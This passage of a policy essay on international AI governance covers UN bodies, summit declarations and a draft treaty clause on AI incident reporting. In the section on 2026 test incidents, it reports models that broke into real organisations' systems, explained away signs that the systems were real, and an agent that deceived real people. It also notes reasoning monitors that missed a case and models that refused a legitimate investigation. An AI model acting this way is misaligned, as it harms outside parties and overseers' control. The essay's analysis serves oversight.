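The UN's work on AI includes many countries that the summits left out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members and assesses evidence on non-military AI, but it is not allowed to tell governments which policies to adopt. In February 2026, 117 states voted in favour of the panel's members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

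The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the programme covered opportunities, risks, unequal access and human oversight. The panel presented a preliminary report the same day, warning that safeguards weren't keeping pace with AI's abilities. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and imposes no duties on attending governments.

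António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. Those concerns could range from unemployment to autonomous weapons, so the figure does not measure agreement on catastrophic risk.

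At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. allAfrica reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that can't carry out these tasks alone. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

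Reports of the Bridgetown call differ on its urgency. In the UN News article, Guterres asks states to "begin discussions". In Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urges them to develop the framework within a year. Both reports can be accurate, but a state that starts talks next November would do what the UN News article describes and still miss the one-year deadline. The call isn't binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

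Xinhua's Chinese report on the summit leaves out the one-year deadline. It also leaves out that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which the agency's English version mentions. Instead it includes Guterres's remark that no single model for dealing with AI risk suits every country. Two reporters may have chosen different details, but a Chinese official who read only the Chinese version would have a milder impression of the call.

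In an interview at the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". These are a customer's demands, since Barbados uses frontier AI but does not build it. Such a switch could protect a ministry from a faulty service, but not from an agent running on computers abroad.

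The final document from Bridgetown, a call to action, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computer chips. Including these requests would probably make a text on frontier safety worth negotiating for many of the governments present.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) mentions a very different agreement, based mainly on self-regulation. The heads of leading AI companies signed it in September, when they met President Trump in the United States. Independent oversight, which Guterres considers essential, would be hard to achieve without American cooperation.

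### Statements by scientists

Scientists have accepted stronger wording than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, brings together researchers from China and Western countries. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, proposed "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Another was that no system should help someone design weapons of mass destruction.

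Two months later, the Seoul ministers also listed self-copying without human approval as a severe risk. The scientists may not have influenced them, since researchers had discussed the danger for years. Prominent Chinese scientists had endorsed a limit on self-copying, but their government didn't sign the ministers' statement.

The Dialogues have since turned to other parts of the problem. Participants at a 2024 meeting in Venice asked states to prepare for AI emergencies, and those in Shanghai in July 2025 warned about systems that deceive their developers. A statement from London in April 2026 concerns AI-enabled attacks, which are closer to the misuse that Russian criminal lawyers and China's Framework 2.0 describe. Participants sign as individuals, and their statements do not bind any state.

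The International AI Safety Report is more closely connected to governments, which commissioned it at Bletchley. Its advisers include nominees of Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and China. The report treats loss of control as a subject for serious study, while making clear that experts disagree about how likely it is. It makes no policy recommendations, and a nominee who comments on a draft does not commit a government to its conclusions. The nominees could still help negotiators. For example, an Indonesian delegation that found nothing on loss of control in its country's law journals could ask the Indonesian adviser to explain the evidence.

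### Signatures compared with the journals

The table covers four texts that name severe risk or call for continued human control. The 2026 columns use the first list of signatories for the Call for Control and the Dutch list for the Paris Call, because both calls remained open to new signatures. The last column repeats the earlier judgments about selected works in each country's main language.

| State | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Call for Control, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 | Catastrophic risk in selected works |
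|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Almost entirely absent |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Existential risk absent |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Existential risk absent |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Absent from commentary on the statute |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | Occasional |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | No | No | A few works, for and against |
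| Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A few works, for and against |
| China | Yes | No | No | No | Detailed in a few works, minor in most |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | No clear example |

States whose legal writers seldom discuss catastrophic risk have signed texts that name it. Indonesia signed two and Japan three. China, which has some of the most detailed scholarly proposals for handling AI disasters, signed only the first text. A country's legal journals are therefore a poor predictor of what its diplomats will accept.

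However, the signatures are weak evidence of concern. A foreign or technology ministry can approve a declaration without consulting any law faculty, and may sign mainly to be part of the group or to gain access to research. Each text also covers several subjects, so Indonesia, for example, could have joined the Seoul statement for its passages on innovation and inclusion, and accepted the paragraph on severe risks because it required no new law. Verbs such as "may" and "could" also made that paragraph easier to accept.

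A missing signature is equally hard to interpret, because summit hosts choose whom to invite and a government may agree with a text but dislike its sponsor. Most of the Arabic works discussed earlier concern the law of Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Libya and Yemen, none of which is listed as a signatory in any of the four columns. The Arab governments that did sign are all in the Gulf. For lawyers in countries such as Iraq or Libya, a UN framework might be the first text on severe AI risk that their government helped to negotiate.

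## Drafting an agreement across different concerns

If governments take up the UN Secretary-General's call for a framework on AI risk, the drafters will have to decide early which harms it should cover. Indonesian lawyers would look for provisions on deepfakes and personal data, Iraqi lawyers for provisions on compensation, and Brazilian lawyers for provisions on discrimination. The few Chinese scholars who plan for AI disasters would look for rules on systems that nobody can stop.

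### Every harm, severe harm or separate tracks

A drafter could list all of these concerns, so that every delegation finds its own in the text and can defend the agreement at home. A long list also hedges against being wrong about which danger comes first. But a bank's biased software and a biological weapon have different causes, and different people can prevent them. A duty general enough to fit both would be something like "take appropriate measures", which a state could satisfy with almost any law.

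Limiting the agreement to severe harm avoids this problem. Few companies train frontier models, so drafters could write precise duties for them, and most states would have little to enforce. But this limit is politically difficult, because negotiators would be asking a government whose citizens lose money to deepfake fraud to work on a danger that its own lawyers hardly discuss. It can also exclude warning signs. When AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, nobody died and the known damage was modest, so an agreement limited to severe harm might not have required anyone to report the break-ins.

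Separate negotiations would let states reach agreement on each subject at a different pace. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights already provides a track for rights. The ozone treaties are an encouraging precedent, since states agreed on a general convention in 1985 and added binding limits on chemicals two years later. However, small foreign ministries can't staff several sets of talks at once, and each government could choose to join only the track that restricts it least. For example, a country with frontier developers might sign the treaty on rights and stay out of the one on laboratories.

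### Safety in exchange for compensation, training or access

Drafters could also link frontier safety to something that countries without frontier developers want, such as compensation for victims abroad, money to train their own testers, or access to models and computing power. The ozone treaties did this through a fund in which richer countries pay poorer countries' compliance costs.

Countries that depend on foreign AI have good reason to ask for access. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GovInsider's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach means for governments* describes how commercial frontier models then refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers instead. A government without that option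 would depend on a foreign provider during an emergency.

Access can also end suddenly. Csernatoni and Pawlak report for the Carnegie Endowment that a 2026 US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend two models for all foreign nationals, which effectively disabled the models for every customer. A promise of access would be worth little unless the treaty also limited such orders.

The case against linking these issues is that it gives every side something to withhold, so talks about shutdown tests could stall over a dispute about computer chips. Access to AI models can also add to the danger, because a model that helps trace an attack may also help someone carry one out. Compensation and training for testers are safer to trade because they don't spread dangerous abilities as much.

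### The argument against copying nuclear arms control

The best-known exchange of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Su and Jia, who teach international affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that AI negotiators shouldn't copy nuclear control.

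Su and Jia identify two errors in comparing AI to nuclear technology. The "disruptive technology" error is to assume that two revolutionary technologies must behave alike. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited range of uses, while AI depends on open research and gains value as it spreads, which makes it more like solar power. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is, though not always where it is, whereas AI regulators and companies share what Su and Jia call a "common ignorance" of both. Inspectors can also monitor scarce materials such as uranium much more easily than algorithms and data.

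The "Cold War" error is to treat the United States and China like the United States and the Soviet Union, although their economies are closely connected and other countries matter more than they did then. Copying the treaty could even speed up a race if states hurried to advance before new rules shut them out. Su and Jia prefer a mix of national rules, technical standards and talks with many participants. They add that nuclear controls followed crises such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, whereas AI had not yet had a comparable one.

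They are right about finished models, especially open ones that anyone can copy. Their argument is weaker for training. Frontier training takes enormous numbers of chips, which only a few companies can afford, so governments can regulate it before a model spreads. The break-ins of 2026 were far less serious than the Cuban crisis, but they reduced the common ignorance, because regulators now understand at least one danger well enough to test for it.

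Nuclear law covers more than arms control. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to warn other states about an accident whose radiation could affect them. It doesn't restrict who may build a reactor, so most of Su and Jia's objections don't apply to it.

### Agreeing on duties without agreeing on reasons

Parties can also agree on what companies and governments must do while leaving open why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of people who all want to protect endangered species, some out of duty to nature, some to keep ecosystems stable and some because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Lawyers likewise support strict liability on grounds of efficiency, fair distribution or basic rights. Arab and Brazilian jurists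 could therefore vote for the same liability clause, each citing their own doctrine.

Sunstein also uses the term for agreement on a broad principle that leaves open how to apply it, as when legislators require regulation to be "reasonable" and let an agency decide what that means. Summit declarations on AI are mostly agreements of this sort, but drafters who want to bind frontier developers need agreement on particular duties.

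In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) recommend Sunstein's approach for AI policy, mainly to people who disagree about whether present or future harms matter more. They warn that such agreements are stopgaps and can be brittle. Suppose states agree that companies must report incidents, some because victims need evidence and others because they want early warnings. If a model then tries to disable its monitor and fails, the first group will think there is nothing to report because there is no victim.

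Drafters can reduce this risk by settling such borderline cases in the text and by stating several reasons for the agreement in the preamble. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's purpose guides its interpretation, so a preamble that mentioned only compensation would support the narrower reading.

Sunstein was mainly writing about judges, who have to decide the case in front of them and whose rulings bind the loser. States can refuse to sign an agreement, so the approach works between them only if each government wants the duty itself, whatever its reasons.

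### Four questions about one incident

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had entered three organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

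A liability lawyer would ask who compensates the organisations. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, victims of such break-ins would most likely sue for negligence and would have to show that the laboratory failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Each publicised break-in makes the next one easier to foresee. The laboratory, the test company and even the victim, if its security was poor, could all blame one another. Criminal law is less certain. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the US computer-crime statute reaches a company whose agent acted without direct instructions. The statute requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish it in such a case.

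A rights lawyer would want to know whose data the models exposed. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of real records. Anthropic reported in September that it had notified all affected parties, but "affected parties" could mean the organisations rather than the people in their databases.

A security lawyer would first need to establish which state was affected, but the July disclosure names neither the organisations nor their countries. A government that found an intruder in a ministry's systems would need to know quickly whether it was a spy, a criminal or somebody's test. In the OpenAI case, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's explanation. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have a legal duty to notify others before it knows who was responsible.

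A safety researcher would ask why the models continued. In July, Anthropic attributed this mainly to their belief that everything was simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Researchers restarted one model from points in its attack record and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real. It usually continued unless the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during the original incident but continued in most of the reruns.

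The incidents don't clearly count as loss of control, because people could have stopped the tests at any time, though they didn't know there was anything to stop. A treaty that covered only loss of control might therefore have missed the incidents.

### Duties that serve all four readers

Four duties would help to answer all of these questions.

| Duty | Liability lawyer | Rights lawyer | Security lawyer | Safety researcher |
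|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records and report incidents | Evidence of fault and cause | People learn that their data was exposed | The affected state learns who did it | A record of what the model did |
| Test before release | A standard for judging carelessness | Fewer leaks | Fewer intrusions from abroad | Dangerous behaviour appears early |
| Stay able to stop the system | Less damage to pay for | The leak ends | The intrusion ends before anyone retaliates | People keep control |
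| Name a responsible party | Someone to sue | Someone to complain to | Someone to call | Someone who must fix the cause |

These readers would still disagree about details. For example, a victim wants to use an incident report as evidence in court, while a security ministry may want to keep it secret.

Tests also need their own precautions, since the incidents happened during tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents with one at the UK AI Security Institute, a public body, which had deliberately given an agent internet access and found that it had tried to deceive real people. Duties that bound only companies would not cover such a case. A reporting duty is also of little use without monitoring. The institute's monitoring raised an alert within four days, and staff contained the activity about an hour later, whereas Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed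 for months.

### Rewriting a clause on loss of control

Suppose a first draft reads: "Parties shall take appropriate measures to prevent loss of control over advanced AI." A Chinese delegate might think of weapons knowledge, while a German delegate might think of personal data. It is also unclear from the sentence who has to do what.

The drafter first replaces the disputed term with a requirement that a "responsible party" remain able to oversee, correct and stop the model. Lawyers who know the EU's AI Act will recognise this requirement from its rule on human oversight. The drafter then enters that party in a public register from the start of training and keeps some of its duties in force if a copy of the model escapes. Arab lawyers can compare this party to the keeper of a dangerous thing, and Indonesian lawyers to the owner of a stray animal.

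The third item is testing before release, which resembles environmental impact assessments and the safety tests that many products must pass. After the events of 2026, the drafter also adds a check that a closed test environment is closed in practice.

Reporting requirements are harder to draft. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which recognise the same four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, and the fourth, California's rule on deception, doesn't apply to tests designed to produce deception. The Hugging Face break-in may fit none of the four. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also describes it as probably below the reporting thresholds.

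If the duty to report depended on finding loss of control or deception, a company would often have to finish its investigation to learn whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that either should be enough to trigger a report but that neither should be necessary. The drafter therefore lists events that an engineer can observe, starting with a model that enters a system "without authorisation". Data protection lawyers already know a similar duty to report breaches, and international lawyers know the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

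The last addition is compensation. The Independent Tribune describes a California law that prevents companies from escaping liability by blaming an AI system they developed or used. The same rule would stop the designers of the Baghdad delivery robot from treating its learning as a "foreign cause".

Back-translation from Spanish then exposes two problems. "Responsible party" becomes *parte responsable*, which can come back as "liable party". Because *Parte* is also the word for a state that has joined a treaty, a reader could conclude that the state must pay. "Operator", a familiar term from nuclear liability treaties, avoids this. "Without authorisation" becomes *sin autorización*, which can come back as "without an official permit", so an intrusion during a test that a ministry had approved might not count. "Without its owner's consent" is clearer. From Chinese, "safety tests" could come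 back as "security tests", so the clause specifies what to test.

The revised clause reads:

> 1. Each Party shall ensure that every frontier model developed in its territory has an operator, named in a public register from the start of training.
> 2. The operator shall remain able to oversee, correct and stop the model, and shall test this ability before release. Before any test in a closed environment, the operator shall check that the model cannot reach outside networks.
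> 3. The operator shall monitor the model, keep records, and notify the national authority within 24 hours of learning that the model has entered a computer system without the owner's consent, copied itself outside the operator's control, or continued after a command to stop. This duty applies even if no damage has occurred.
> 4. The authority shall promptly inform affected States. The operator shall inform the owners of affected systems and the people whose data the model exposed.
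> 5. Victims in any country may claim compensation from the operator, who may not plead that the model acted on its own.
> 6. These duties also bind public bodies. Paragraphs 3 to 5 continue to apply to copies that have left the operator's control.

The drafters would still have to define "frontier model", probably with an adjustable compute threshold, and write a separate clause on weapons. They would also have to decide who pays if a thief steals a model.

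Under paragraph 3, a national authority would have heard about the three Anthropic incidents by 25 July, the day after the company identified them. Effective monitoring from the start might have brought that forward by months. However, Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

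### Two drafts that would fail

Negotiators short of time might settle on a sentence like "AI shall remain safe and under human control." Nobody would object to it, but *anquan* in the Chinese text could mean protection from hackers, and *contrôle humain* in the French text could mean an official who approves each decision. A third delegation could read the sentence as requiring a shutdown switch. After an incident like Anthropic's, each delegation could apply a different test, and none could show a breach.

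Stix and Maas call agreement on such vague principles a worst-of-both-worlds outcome, because it discourages further debate without producing a concrete policy. Vague terms are easier to defend when the agreement names a body that must define them by a set date, much as legislators leave an agency to define "reasonable".

The opposite mistake is to include every concern. Suppose a treaty lists eight kinds of harm, from discrimination to loss of control, and lets each state choose three as national priorities. Of the 56 possible combinations, 20 include neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control. A state with frontier developers could choose privacy, fraud and jobs, pass a useful law on each, and comply fully even if its laboratories changed nothing. Drafters can keep the long list and avoid this problem by making the duties on frontier developers compulsory and putting the choice of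 priorities in a separate article.

### What better framing could change

A diplomat could reasonably object that power and rivalry decide agreements and that legal scholarship matters little. Su and Jia provide some support for this. They note that people often choose a historical comparison because it suits a policy they already want, which means the comparison didn't shape the policy. Their example is American hawks who use the Cold War to win support for a hard line on China.

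No wording would persuade the United States to admit foreign inspectors against its interests, or China to accept a limit it thought would preserve an American lead. Better framing wouldn't stop either government from restricting exports. If both stayed out, the treaty wouldn't cover most frontier training, however many other states joined.

Framing can still remove disagreements that come from wording rather than interests. It also matters after states sign a treaty, when their lawyers have to turn it into statutes and their judges have to apply them. For example, an Iraqi ministry could enact a duty on the keeper of a dangerous thing much faster than one on "misaligned agents".

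A text that many countries' lawyers already understand would also be ready if a disaster changed what governments want. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and states adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines the year before. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed, but the convention let states choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Governments might well insist on a similar exception for military AI.
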